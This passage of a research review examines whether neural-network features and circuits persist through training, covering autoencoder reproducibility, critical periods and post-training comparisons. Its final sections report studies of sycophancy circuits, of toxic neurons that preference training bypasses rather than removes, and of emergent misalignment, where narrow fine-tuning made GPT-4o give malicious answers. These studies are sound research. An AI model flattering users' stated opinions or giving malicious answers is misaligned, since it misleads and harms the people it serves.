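In Pythia-160M, the long-lived features with the clearest meanings had little effect on the loss. A language model labelled each long-lived feature from the tokens that activated it most. It gave 32 of them a label with high or medium confidence, such as discourse markers and word endings. The other 19 mostly fired on broken characters, fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, and HTML separators. Removing the 32 raised the loss by 0.001 nats, compared with 0.91 nats for the other 19.

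The researchers argue that the long-lived set is more than an artefact of how text is split into tokens, because the 32 interpretable features meet all the same criteria. This reasonably supports the claim that these features persist, but not the claim that the model depends on them, because almost all of the measured effect comes from the other 19. The interval for that effect is also very wide, from 0.06 to 2.55, which suggests that the effect is concentrated in a few passages, perhaps those with many unusual characters. The evidence from Pythia-160M therefore does not show that the model relies heavily on meaningful features formed early in training.

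The study also tests whether long-lived features can be predicted at step 1,000. In Pythia-160M, a classifier using six statistics, mostly about firing patterns, ranked a future long-lived feature above another feature about 80% of the time. Identifying the actual long-lived features is harder because they are so rare. Only four of the 37 features the classifier rated most likely were long-lived, a precision of 10.8%, compared with 1.2% for random picks. The early firing patterns therefore carry information, but most features chosen for monitoring this way would be the wrong ones.

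By the end of training, 64% of the active features in Pythia-160M were connected to the long-lived set through the containment hierarchy. The researchers describe the set as seeding later development. But the connections are based only on which features fire on the same tokens, so they do not show that the early features caused the later ones to form.

### How often two dictionaries agree

All these survival figures depend on the dictionaries being reproducible. If two autoencoders trained on the same activations learn different features, then matching across checkpoints will make features seem to appear and disappear even in a model that has stopped changing.

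Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting weights. They counted two features as the same if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions was at least 0.7. On average, a feature from one dictionary reappeared in another about 75% of the time, but the rate varied widely between features. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, while about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer.

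Agreement depends on the type of autoencoder. These dictionaries used the TopK method, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features at each token. When the researchers used a sparsity penalty instead, at least 76% of features reappeared nearly always and under 1% almost never, though the dictionaries explained less of the variance in the activations. With TopK, allowing more features to be active at once made the dictionaries less reproducible. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in Pythia-70M. With 64 active features per token, 64% of the dictionary reappeared in both of two other runs, compared with only 3% at 256. Most features in the dictionaries with 256 active features never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% reappeared in both runs.

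Feature stability also depends heavily on how long the autoencoders train. Among the features that Lim and colleagues could classify as stable or unstable, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) used a stricter cosine threshold of 0.9 and found that agreement between seeds rose with training but was only 20% at 200 million activations. When Li instead trained the same kind of autoencoder with many passes over a sample of 12,288 activations, agreement was practically zero.

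| Dictionary | Training activations | Cosine needed for a match | Features that reappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 16,384 features (Gerasimov and colleagues) | 1 billion | 0.7 | 52% in at least 95% of other runs |
| Pythia-70M, 8,192 features (Lim and colleagues) | 1 billion | 0.7 | 64% in both of two other runs |
| Pythia-160M, 12,288 features (Lim and colleagues) | 1 billion | 0.7 | 67% in both of two other runs |
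| Pythia-70M, 16,384 features (Li) | 200 million | 0.9 | 20% in one other run |
| The same, fitted to a tiny sample (Li) | 12,288, repeated | 0.9 | 0.004% in one other run |

More training does not remove the problem entirely. In GPT-2, the share of features that almost never reappeared levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The first three rows may also overstate agreement, because all the runs in each comparison processed the activations in the same order.

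The autoencoders in *Features have life history. And we should care* were trained far less than most of these. Each was trained for 4,000 steps on batches of 64 activations, which makes 256,000 activations in total, though an appendix gives the total as 128,000. The dictionaries for Pythia-160M had 49,152 features, of which 32 could be active at a time, so even at the higher total the average feature was active only about 170 times during training. The researchers repeated the analysis with other seeds and with more training. The number of long-lived features varied by at most 12% across seeds, which shows that the size of the set is reproducible, but not that the same features belong to it each time.

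### Births and deaths without any change in the model

A feature counts as surviving from step 1,000 to the end only if it is matched five times in a row, so small disagreements between dictionaries compound. The table shows what the apparent survival rate would be if the model never changed and every feature had the same chance of being matched each time.

| Chance of a match at each link | Apparent survival over five links |
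|---|---|
| 95% | 77% |
| 75% | 24% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 36% | 0.6% |

Features differ in how likely they are to reappear in another dictionary. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, 52% of features almost always reappeared, which alone would give a survival rate of at least 40% over five links. That is close to the 43% reported for the broadest features in Pythia-160M, even though the GPT-2 dictionaries had thousands of times more training. Dictionary noise could therefore account for much of the apparent loss of broad features. False matches would inflate the reported survival rates, but otherwise those rates are best read as lower bounds on the share of features that lasted.

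Noise may also account for part of the gap between broad and narrow features. In GPT-2, features that almost never reappeared were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for those that nearly always did. Masking the rarely reproduced features also harmed the model's predictions much less. However, Lim and colleagues found that firing frequency alone only weakly predicted whether a feature would reappear, so breadth is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

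The study counts a feature as alive only if it fires on at least 0.5% of positions, which also works against narrow features. If a feature fires on 110 of the 20,000 positions at one checkpoint and 90 at the next, the study counts it as dead. The threshold is nearly eight times the average firing rate in those dictionaries, so most features never enter the analysis. The survival rates therefore provide little evidence about specialised features, such as one that fires on a particular person's name.

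The study also reports that features form and disappear about 40 times faster per step in the first 1% of training than afterwards. Constant noise in each comparison would also look like a slowdown per step, because the gaps between checkpoints grow from 1,000 steps to as many as 40,000. Dictionaries for an untrained network are also much less reproducible, as Gerasimov and colleagues found for a randomly initialised GPT-2, and this would inflate the number of births in the first interval. But the slowdown is probably partly real. When each birth is weighted by the number of tokens the new feature fires on, births in Pythia-160M fell from 1.29 million in the first 1,000 steps to 154,000 in the next 9,000.

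The largest extinction in the study occurred in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where the number of active features fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000 while the model's loss kept improving. The layer's activations had become concentrated in a few dimensions, about 13 by the end of training, and the autoencoder could no longer describe them. Replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction hurt the model's performance more than replacing them with their average. Ten times as much autoencoder training did not bring the features back. The researchers compare the event to a critical period, a window in which disruption does lasting damage, but the drop mainly shows that the dictionary stopped working in that layer and has little to do with the model forgetting features.

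### Subspaces that outlast single features

A feature that does not reappear may still be present in another form. Suppose several properties of the text vary within one plane of the activation space. Many different sets of directions can reconstruct the activations in that plane about equally well, so two autoencoders may learn different sets. Few of their features will then match, even though both autoencoders capture the same properties.

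Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, using 80 features with independent directions and 20 confined to a plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the features in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the features that rarely reappeared also occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones. The main directions spanned by the unstable features from one seed described the unstable features from another seed almost as well as they described those from their own seed.

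This supports the idea that subspaces are more stable than single features, but some of the overlap between seeds is expected by chance because the subspaces are large. The unstable features effectively occupied about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of a typical vector's squared length.

Li's evidence has a stronger control. Li tried to rebuild each feature direction from one seed as a sum of a few directions from another seed. A single direction was enough for only 20% of them, but allowing sums, typically of about five directions, raised the total to 71%. As a control, Li randomly rotated the second dictionary, and then none could be rebuilt. So most features in one dictionary are recombinations of features in the other. In a checkpoint study with one-to-one matching, such a recombination would look like one feature disappearing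 and several new ones appearing.

### Measuring the noise in a survival study

Researchers can measure how much of the turnover in a survival study is noise by training two autoencoders from different seeds at every checkpoint. Matching these two with the same rule used across checkpoints shows how much agreement to expect when the model has not changed. Suppose 60% of features match between two dictionaries at step 10,000, and 54% match between step 10,000 and step 40,000. Relative to the 60% baseline, only about a tenth of the matches are lost, whereas counting every unmatched feature as dead would put the losses at 46%. Researchers should make this comparison separately for broad and narrow features, because their reproducibility differs, and repeat it with shuffled matches to see how many arise by chance.

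Training extra autoencoders at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, but a method from Lim and colleagues could avoid some of it. They used six statistics from a single dictionary to predict which features would reappear in other runs. The best predictor was how close a feature's direction lay to those of its nearest neighbours, with features in crowded regions more likely to reappear. A classifier trained on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. A classifier trained on dictionaries fitted to 50 million tokens did much worse on dictionaries fitted to a billion. A survival study could use such a classifier to follow only the features likely to be reproducible, provided that the autoencoders had similar amounts of training.

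The matching rule also needs a test, because two features can correlate without doing the same thing. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested this in image models by removing a feature, separately removing its match from another seed's dictionary, and comparing the resulting changes in the model's output. The second change closely reproduced the first for 12% to 70% of matched pairs, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, and for no pairs when the matches were shuffled.

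Li also gives a cheaper measure that compares what the two features add to the layer itself. If *c* is the cosine similarity of their directions, *ρ* the cosine similarity of their activations across tokens, and *s* the ratio of their overall strengths, the relative error from substituting one for the other is

1 + *s*² − 2*scρ*

An error of 0 means the two features contribute exactly the same thing, and Li predicts that substitution will succeed at an error of 0.25 or below. For features that are usually inactive, *ρ* is close to the ordinary correlation used to match checkpoints. A pair with a correlation of 0.5 would then have an error of about 1, the same as adding nothing, even if the two features had identical directions and strengths.

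A threshold of 0.5 is therefore too lenient to establish that two features have the same function. It may still identify the same feature if the dictionaries are well trained. In Lim and colleagues' dictionaries, matched features had a median correlation of 0.90, while the next-best candidates had at most 0.03, so any threshold between these values would select nearly the same pairs. Across checkpoints, the directions may also have rotated together with the weights that read them, and Li's measure would wrongly count that as a difference. Ablating the matched feature at both checkpoints, as with circuits, would avoid this problem.

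## Experiments that change early training and look for lasting traces

A feature found both at step 1,000 and at the end of training may be there at the end because it formed early, or the data might have produced it eventually anyway, as seems likely for the structure that Pythia shares with Mamba. Observing a single run cannot distinguish these explanations, however well the features are matched, and neither can ablating the finished model. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, point out that ablation tests whether a model needs a component at that moment, not whether it needed the component to learn. Removing a structure could even do damage after the structure has lost its function, because other parts of the network have adapted to its presence.

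To test whether early training leaves lasting traces, researchers change the early phase, give all the runs the same training afterwards, and compare the results. (Freeze training is also an intervention, but it changes the later phase.) If the runs still differ, training is history-dependent. They may differ in behaviour, in their representations, or in which components perform a given function, and a difference in one need not mean a difference in the others.

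### Reversed task order, then identical training

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, used this design on small networks that classify handwritten digits from MNIST. The two networks in each pair started with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, with ten passes through the data for each group, and the other learned the groups in reverse order. Mutlu then trained both on all ten digits, with the same batches in the same order, because comparing them before this step would mostly have shown that each had forgotten its first group.

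The history score is 1 minus the average CKA between the two networks at two chosen layers. Mutlu counted a pair as matched in behaviour once both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and their accuracies differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Sixteen of the 20 pairs met these criteria within 10,000 updates. Their average history score at that point was 0.139, and the two networks in a pair disagreed on about 3% of test images.

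In a separate experiment with five pairs, Mutlu extended the shared training to 50,000 updates, or about 128 passes through the data. The average score was 0.153 after 10,000 updates and 0.190 at the end, when the networks were 98.5% and 98.3% accurate. Five pairs are too few to show that the score was rising, but it was clearly not falling towards zero. The effect also appeared when both early tasks used the same ten digits, upright in one and rotated by 90 degrees in the other.

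New linear classifiers trained on the networks' activations did equally well, to within half a percentage point, when they had 500 labelled examples per digit, so the networks had not lost different information. Part of the difference may come from units that stop learning when they are inactive. Using units that keep a small gradient when inactive lowered the final score from 0.155 to 0.115, but with five pairs the drop was not statistically significant.

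Mutlu does not call the trace permanent, because the experiments followed it for only 50,000 updates, and limits the conclusion to small networks on MNIST as measured by CKA. The experiments also include no pairs of networks that learned the tasks in the same order from differently shuffled batches. Such pairs would differ somewhat too, so it is unclear how much of the 0.139 is due to task order.

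### When a run commits to an outcome

Shuffling alone can make a large difference. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained image classifiers for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training the copies on the same images in different random orders. They then mixed the two sets of final weights, *W*₁ and *W*₂, in varying proportions and measured the error *E* of each mixture. The error barrier is

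max *E*(*αW*₁ + (1 − *α*)*W*₂) − ½(*E*(*W*₁) + *E*(*W*₂))

where the maximum is over values of *α* from 0 to 1. If the barrier is close to zero, the copies lie in one connected region of low error, a relationship called linear mode connectivity.

When the researchers made the copies before any training, the mixtures of all but the smallest network did no better than guessing. The barrier disappeared when they made the copies later, after 3% of training for a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and 20% for a 50-layer one on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. From then on, the order of the data no longer changed which region the run ended in. The smallest network, trained on MNIST, was stable from the start, so shuffling may account for less of the difference in Mutlu's experiment than it would in a larger network.

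This commitment holds only for reshuffled versions of the same data. New data might still move the network to a different region, and two networks in the same region might not have the same features.

The researchers used the test to study the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a small subnetwork that could have reached full accuracy if trained alone from its original starting weights. To find one, researchers train the whole network, delete the smallest weights, rewind the others to their earlier values and retrain. In larger networks, rewinding to the start fails, but rewinding to a point early in training works. The subnetworks that succeed are those that have already become stable to shuffling.

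Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, studied what those first steps contribute. In the 20-layer network, rewinding to step 500, less than 1% of the way through training, was enough for a subnetwork with 17% of the weights to match the original. Shuffling the weights within each layer at that point removed the benefit, so their arrangement matters. The correct labels mattered less, since first training the network to recognise how far an image had been rotated prepared it about as well, though this took 40 passes through the data instead of 1.25. Pretraining on random labels did not help. Some of the benefit of early training therefore comes from the structure of the images, and a network can acquire it in more than one way.

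In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) examined what a ticket preserves, using a network simple enough for its features to be read directly. The network has to detect whether all four inputs are on in at least one of several groups. A neuron can support a positive answer by responding positively to all four inputs of a group, or count against one by responding positively to one input and negatively to the other three. The researchers measured how many of these four signs were wrong before the subnetwork was trained. Among the places that later held a finished detector, 69% had at most one wrong sign in tickets rewound to the start of training, compared with 79% in tickets rewound to the tenth pass and 55% in randomly chosen subnetworks of the same size.

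Retraining often rebuilt the same detector on a different neuron, so the ticket preserved a set of possible detectors more reliably than it preserved particular components. The task and data never changed, and Bebchuk and Shavit restrict their claim to small networks that compute logical formulas.

### Critical periods and the size of the updates

A critical period is a stage of early development in which a temporary deprivation does lasting harm. For example, children whose cataracts are treated late may never regain normal vision in the affected eye. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for the same effect in image classifiers. They blurred CIFAR-10 images by shrinking them from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again. After a varying number of passes through the training data, they removed the blur and trained for another 160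 passes on clean images. Networks that had seen blurred images for more than the first 40 to 60 passes ended up much less accurate, with up to three times the normal error.

The harm depended on when the images were blurred as well as for how long. Blurring them for 40 passes did the most harm around pass 30 and little or none late in training. Turning the images upside down or permuting the labels had no lasting effect, and replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them. The network learns nothing about photographs from noise, but it learns from blurred images that photographs contain no fine detail.

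To explain the timing, Achille and colleagues measured how strongly the network's predictions depend on its weights. Their measure is the trace of the Fisher information,

tr(*F*) = E ‖∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*)‖²

which is the average squared length of the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the weights, over images *x* and labels *y* drawn from the network's own predictions. It rose steeply early in training and then fell while accuracy was still improving. Sensitivity to blur followed much the same curve. In a network that had seen blurred images for too long, the upper layers held most of this information, and clean images no longer shifted it back to the middle layers.

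The falling learning rate may explain part of the effect more simply. It fell by 3% with each pass, so after 60 passes it was 16% of its starting value, and the updates may have become too small to undo the early learning. Achille and colleagues also found a critical period with a constant learning rate, but that rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the main runs' starting rate.

Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the effect of early blur on accuracy, then reset the learning rate to its initial value when the blur ended. This almost closed the accuracy gap, and higher restart values worked better than lower ones. A similar gap, caused by training at first on only 1,000 images, disappeared entirely. So early blur can leave a trace that survives a long period of clean data, but how much remains depends heavily on the size of the later updates.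 *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) finds critical periods in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically, with stronger effects in deeper ones.

### A first language that does not last

Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, tested for critical periods in GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a model that fills in hidden words. People who move to a new country as adults seldom forget their first language entirely, but they usually find a second one harder to learn than a child would. The researchers trained the models on 600 million tokens of one language, going through the text six times, and then on the same amount of another.

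The models showed neither effect. When they learned English first and then German or Finnish, they forgot almost all their English. Extending the training on each language to 48 passes did not prevent them from forgetting the first language, but mixing that language into the later data did. Early exposure did not help with the second language either. Models that did not see English until the second half of training generally ended up at least as good at it as models that saw both languages throughout.

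The researchers could produce both human effects by penalizing changes to weights that were important for the first language, as estimated from the Fisher information. The penalty preserved some of the first language but made the second harder to learn. An early capability can thus persist through a change of data if training limits how far the important weights move. Ordinary training did not preserve the first language in this experiment, but the learning rate restarted with the second language, which may have made forgetting easier.

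A model that performs poorly in a language may still retain some of the features it used for that language. After the switch in training language, scores fell less on tests that allowed fine-tuning on English than on tests that did not. A more direct check would be to test whether the model relearns its first language faster than a new model learns it.

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about later learning. They trained language models with 100 million to a billion parameters on code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of training and mostly on English for the second. These models ended with a higher loss on English than models trained on English in both halves, but the comparison models had about twice as much English data. Harwani and Zheng reply that each half was long enough for the models largely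 to converge. However, the amount of English mattered in Constantinescu and colleagues' experiments, where models trained only on English beat bilingual ones whatever the order of the languages. The higher loss therefore can't be attributed entirely to harm from the early data.

### Suppressing attention to syntax

Chen and colleagues kept the training data the same but changed what BERT could learn from it. BERT is trained to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. At around step 20,000, some of its attention heads abruptly start to attend to grammatically linked words, such as an adjective and its noun. Soon afterwards, the model starts doing well on BLiMP, which tests whether a model scores a grammatical sentence higher than an ungrammatical one.

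To control the pattern, the researchers added a term to the training loss:

*L* = *L*(prediction) + *λ* Σ *γ*(*i*, *j*)

The sum runs over grammatically linked words *i* and *j*, and *γ* is the largest attention weight between them. A positive *λ* suppresses syntactic attention and a negative one promotes it. These were the results after 100,000 steps.

| Syntactic attention | Prediction loss | BLiMP accuracy |
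|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training weakened the model's grammar, which supports the view that the model needs this attention to learn some grammar. Brief suppression helped slightly, but the advantage was no longer significant with longer training.

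Longer suppression had a more lasting effect. At around step 6,000, the loss of the suppressed models began to fall in a way that suggested they had learned a different strategy. If the researchers lifted the suppression well before then, syntactic attention still appeared, sometimes sooner and more strongly than usual. If they lifted it much later, syntactic attention never rose suddenly, even though the model could now learn the pattern from the same text. Lifting it during the change of strategy produced the worst models.

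This is good evidence that a language model's early state can determine which mechanism it develops later. But the penalty applies to attention between linked words for any purpose, so it may suppress more than syntax. Also, the text was the same before and after, so the experiment does not show whether the alternative strategy would survive different data.

### An early circuit that outlasts its advantage

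Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, tracked a known circuit through a change of training data. They trained a 127-million-parameter transformer on one kind of text, replaced its tokenizer, token vectors and output matrix while keeping the layers in between, and then trained it on English web pages. In one version, the early text was English with every word replaced by its part of speech, giving sequences such as determiner, adjective, noun.

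This model formed induction heads in the early phase and kept them. The researchers repeated the second phase with three seeds and compared which heads ended up as induction heads. The average overlap between runs was 0.87, and the heads common to all three were exactly those from the early phase. Three runs that started from the same untrained network had no induction heads in common, so the early phase had determined which heads would serve as induction heads.

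The early phase did not have a lasting effect on performance. The model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) was at one point 17% lower than that of a model without the early phase, but this lead was gone after 100 million words. Most of the lead disappeared while the other model was forming its own induction heads. A model that had started with ordinary English kept a lead of only about 4%.

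Fittschen and colleagues then tested whether the circuit was responsible for the early advantage. They copied six heads and the first layer from the model that had started with English into an otherwise random network. After 30 million words of further training, this network had 79% of the full advantage, compared with 37% when the six heads were chosen at random. Resetting the same parts in the original model left 6% of the advantage. A circuit they built by hand, without copying any trained weights, gave the whole advantage, so the advantage came from the circuit's function rather than from any knowledge of English stored in it.

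Other early structure can last longer. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) first trained models on formal languages, strings of symbols generated by strict rules. Attention heads acquired during this training remained crucial for the models' grammar after training on natural language. Fittschen and colleagues tried one of these languages, made of matched brackets. Training on it produced no induction heads and a smaller initial advantage, but the model's perplexity was still about 5% lower after 100 million words, and by 300 million words starting with brackets worked better than starting with English.

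### Changed data and larger models

These experiments differ in how much support the later data gave to what the network had learned early.

| Early phase | Later data | What lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Digit groups in reversed order | Both groups mixed | Different representations, similar accuracy |
| First few percent of an image run | The same images, reshuffled | The region of low error |
| Blurred photographs | Clean photographs | Lower accuracy, mostly removed by larger updates |
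| One human language | Another language | Little of the first language |
| No syntactic attention | The same text | A different strategy and weaker grammar |
| Parts of speech | English words | The positions of the induction heads |

The induction heads are the clearest case of an early mechanism lasting through a change of data, but copying repeated sequences also helps a model predict English. Knowing German helps little with predicting English, and the German was largely lost. Persistence in ordinary pretraining, where the data stay broadly similar, is therefore weak evidence that a structure would survive a change to data it doesn't help predict.

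Changes made later in training can also leave lasting traces. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) took a billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had already seen 49 billion tokens and varied only the next 500 million. After identical fine-tuning, the versions performed alike on standard tests but responded differently to further identical training. To show that the early phase has special influence, an experiment has to compare an early change with an equally large later one, as Achille and colleagues did by shifting a period of blurred images to different points in training.

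The image experiments show that early training can have lasting effects, but the size and timing of those effects may not carry over to large language models. Achille and colleagues had to blur the images for at least 40 passes through the data, a fifth or more of the whole run, before the damage became severe. In language models, many features form in the first few percent of training, and the model sees most of its text only once or a few times. The point of commitment came much later on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, so it is not a fixed fraction of training.

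Early training may have less lasting effect on larger networks because they have spare capacity. In image experiments by Harwani and Zheng, small networks that first learned random labels stayed worse at the real task, while sufficiently large ones ended up almost unaffected. The small networks reused more of the same units for both tasks. The effect probably depends on model size relative to the amount of data, since their language models still showed a gap at a billion parameters when the data grew with the model. A large model trained on trillions of tokens could therefore show a lasting effect or almost none.

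## Comparisons before and after post-training: whether pretrained structure is kept, rerouted or overwritten

Post-training is a harder test of persistence than further pretraining because the data and the objective change. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues. Preference training then teaches it to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning (RL) rewards answers that a grader scores highly. A structure that ordinary text kept reinforcing during pretraining may get no reinforcement from these stages.

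Post-training is short, and Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) note in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that fine-tuning often uses a learning rate ten to a thousand times lower than pretraining. A structure might therefore survive only because the weights hardly move. Before-and-after comparisons also start from the end of pretraining, so they can show whether a structure lasts through post-training but not how early it formed.

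### Early studies: wrappers, circuits and bypassed vectors

Jain and colleagues used small transformers whose abilities they knew in advance. They compiled some from a program and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. One model could count how often a certain letter occurred, and they fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In some of the fine-tuning data, the two counts always differed by the same amount, so the model could keep counting the old letter and add a constant.

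Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuned models often learned a small transformation, which they call a wrapper, on top of an intact ability. The wrapper was often in the later half of the network. Removing a few weights or neurons, or training for a few steps on the original task, restored the old behaviour. But they had made sure that the model already had an ability relevant to the new task, so the result is weaker evidence about tasks for which pretraining provides nothing useful.

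Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied LLaMA-7B in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. Their prompts listed the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F") and then asked what one of them contained. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads that tracks the queried box's position in the list and retrieves the object from that position. They then tested these 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, with every other head ablated.

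| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, all heads | Accuracy, original 72 heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, through small added matrices | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

The circuit's components and algorithm both persisted, and the circuit worked better after arithmetic training. However, the original heads account for only 6 or 7 of the 16 percentage points gained. Fine-tuning also extended the circuit. When Prakash and colleagues searched for it again in the arithmetic models, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original ones.

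Post-training often has to suppress a behaviour rather than improve it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training, to make GPT-2 medium less toxic. They identified MLP neurons whose output vectors promote toxic words. DPO cut the model's toxicity score on difficult prompts from 0.453 to 0.208, yet the weights, including those of the toxic neurons, barely changed (cosine similarity above 0.99). Many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the residual stream so that these neurons fired less.

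Multiplying the input weights of seven of the neurons by ten brought the toxicity score back to 0.458. This shows that the old vectors still work, although amplifying them so much might make any version of the model more toxic. The vectors and their directions persisted in the model but had less effect on its output. The change was spread over many layers, unlike Jain and colleagues' wrappers. Lee and colleagues suspect that this is because DPO penalizes the model for moving far from its original predictions and ordinary fine-tuning does not.

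*SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reported a similar result in 2024 after applying sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on base models to the chat versions. In Mistral-7B's chat model, replacing activations with the base SAE's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.10, compared with 0.08 for an SAE trained on the chat model. But the base SAE explained only 61% of the variance in the chat model's activations, against 69% for the chat SAE. It also failed on the fewer than 1% of activations that were unusually large, and the transfer did not work for the first version of Gemma 2B.

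### What reinforcement learning changes

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 13 checkpoints of RL on mathematics. They trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from all 13, so each feature had the same direction at every checkpoint. Only about ten features changed substantially, and the changes were largest near the output. The strengthened features mostly fired on arithmetic operators and formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the markers around formulas.

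To test whether these features explained the improvement, Du and colleagues added the features' directions to the starting model. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly more than the 17.5% that RL achieved. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less in both cases, so most of the early gain came from putting answers in the required format.

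Longer training had a larger effect, and after another 2,000 steps, accuracy regardless of format had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues also found features that the model needed for arithmetic. Adding these to the starting model recovered little of the gain from RL, so adding fixed feature directions evidently cannot reproduce everything that RL changes.

A test of a related model used 29 problems that it got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved every one at least once in 64 attempts, so RL had made existing solutions more likely. These models are small, and the main one had been through post-training before the experiment began, so the results are weak evidence about long RL runs on much larger models.

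### Available information and information in use

A representation is available if researchers can read it from the activations or trigger it by intervening, and in use if the model's output depends on it. The bypassed toxic neurons were available but mostly unused. Post-training can also bring an unused representation into use.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model writes something like "Wait" and tries another approach. They ran base Llama-3.1-8B on text written by a reasoning model derived from it. They computed a direction by subtracting the base model's average activation elsewhere in the text from its average activation shortly before backtracking. Adding this direction to the reasoning model made it backtrack more, but adding it to the base model did not. The corresponding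 direction from the reasoning model was similar (cosine 0.74) and also didn't make the base model backtrack. The base model's direction had persisted through finetuning and gained a causal role in backtracking. It cannot be the whole mechanism, because the reasoning model sometimes backtracked when the direction was absent.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) measured separately whether information was available in a model's activations and whether the model used it, in six open base models and their post-trained versions. In every model, linear classifiers trained on the activations could tell almost perfectly whether a negated statement was true. Several base models nevertheless gave answers that did not reflect this information, and post-training corrected those answers.

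Post-training made answers worse on another task, distinguishing German texts written by people from those written by AI. The classifiers could tell the two apart, but the models could not do so in their answers, and post-training lowered the answers' sensitivity by an average of 0.34 standard deviations. Adding 2,000 labelled examples from news texts to the fine-tuning data improved the answers on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages. A small amount of training can thus change whether a model's answers agree with the information it has or contradict it.

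A classifier can pick up information that the model never uses, so Laubrock also swapped internal states between checkpoints. From the middle layers upwards, the states at the question and answer positions carried the change in authorship judgments and those at the text positions did not, but the weights responsible for the change were in the early layers. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) likewise finds that the effect of post-trained late layers can depend on changes in the layers below. It is therefore too simple to describe post-training in general as a wrapper in the last few layers.

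Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied sycophancy in *Many Biases, One Circuit* by adding misleading cues such as "I think the answer is B" to multiple-choice questions. In three of the five models they tested, replacing the outputs of eight attention heads with their outputs on the same questions without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the mistakes the cues caused. Copying the base model's query and output weights for such heads into the post-trained model made little difference, so post-training had not built the behaviour into those weights.

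Most base models already followed cues in plain text, but they rarely did so in chat format because they could hardly answer questions that way. Fine-tuning the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with misleading cues, made it follow cues in chat. Later RL strengthened the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons. In two models, swapping the attention patterns of six middle layers between the pre-RL and post-RL checkpoints moved each checkpoint's cue effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other's.

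*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also compares a base model with its instruction-tuned version. Post-training barely changed the heads that retrieve the answer but amplified those that carry a stated opinion. Gupta and colleagues found that the circuit matters much less outside multiple choice, where it plays only a modest role in sycophancy.

### Persona features and emergent misalignment

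Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code or give bad advice can also make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for its cause in GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on pretraining text, then used it to compare the already post-trained GPT-4o before and after this narrow fine-tuning. From the 1,000 features whose activation rose most, they selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

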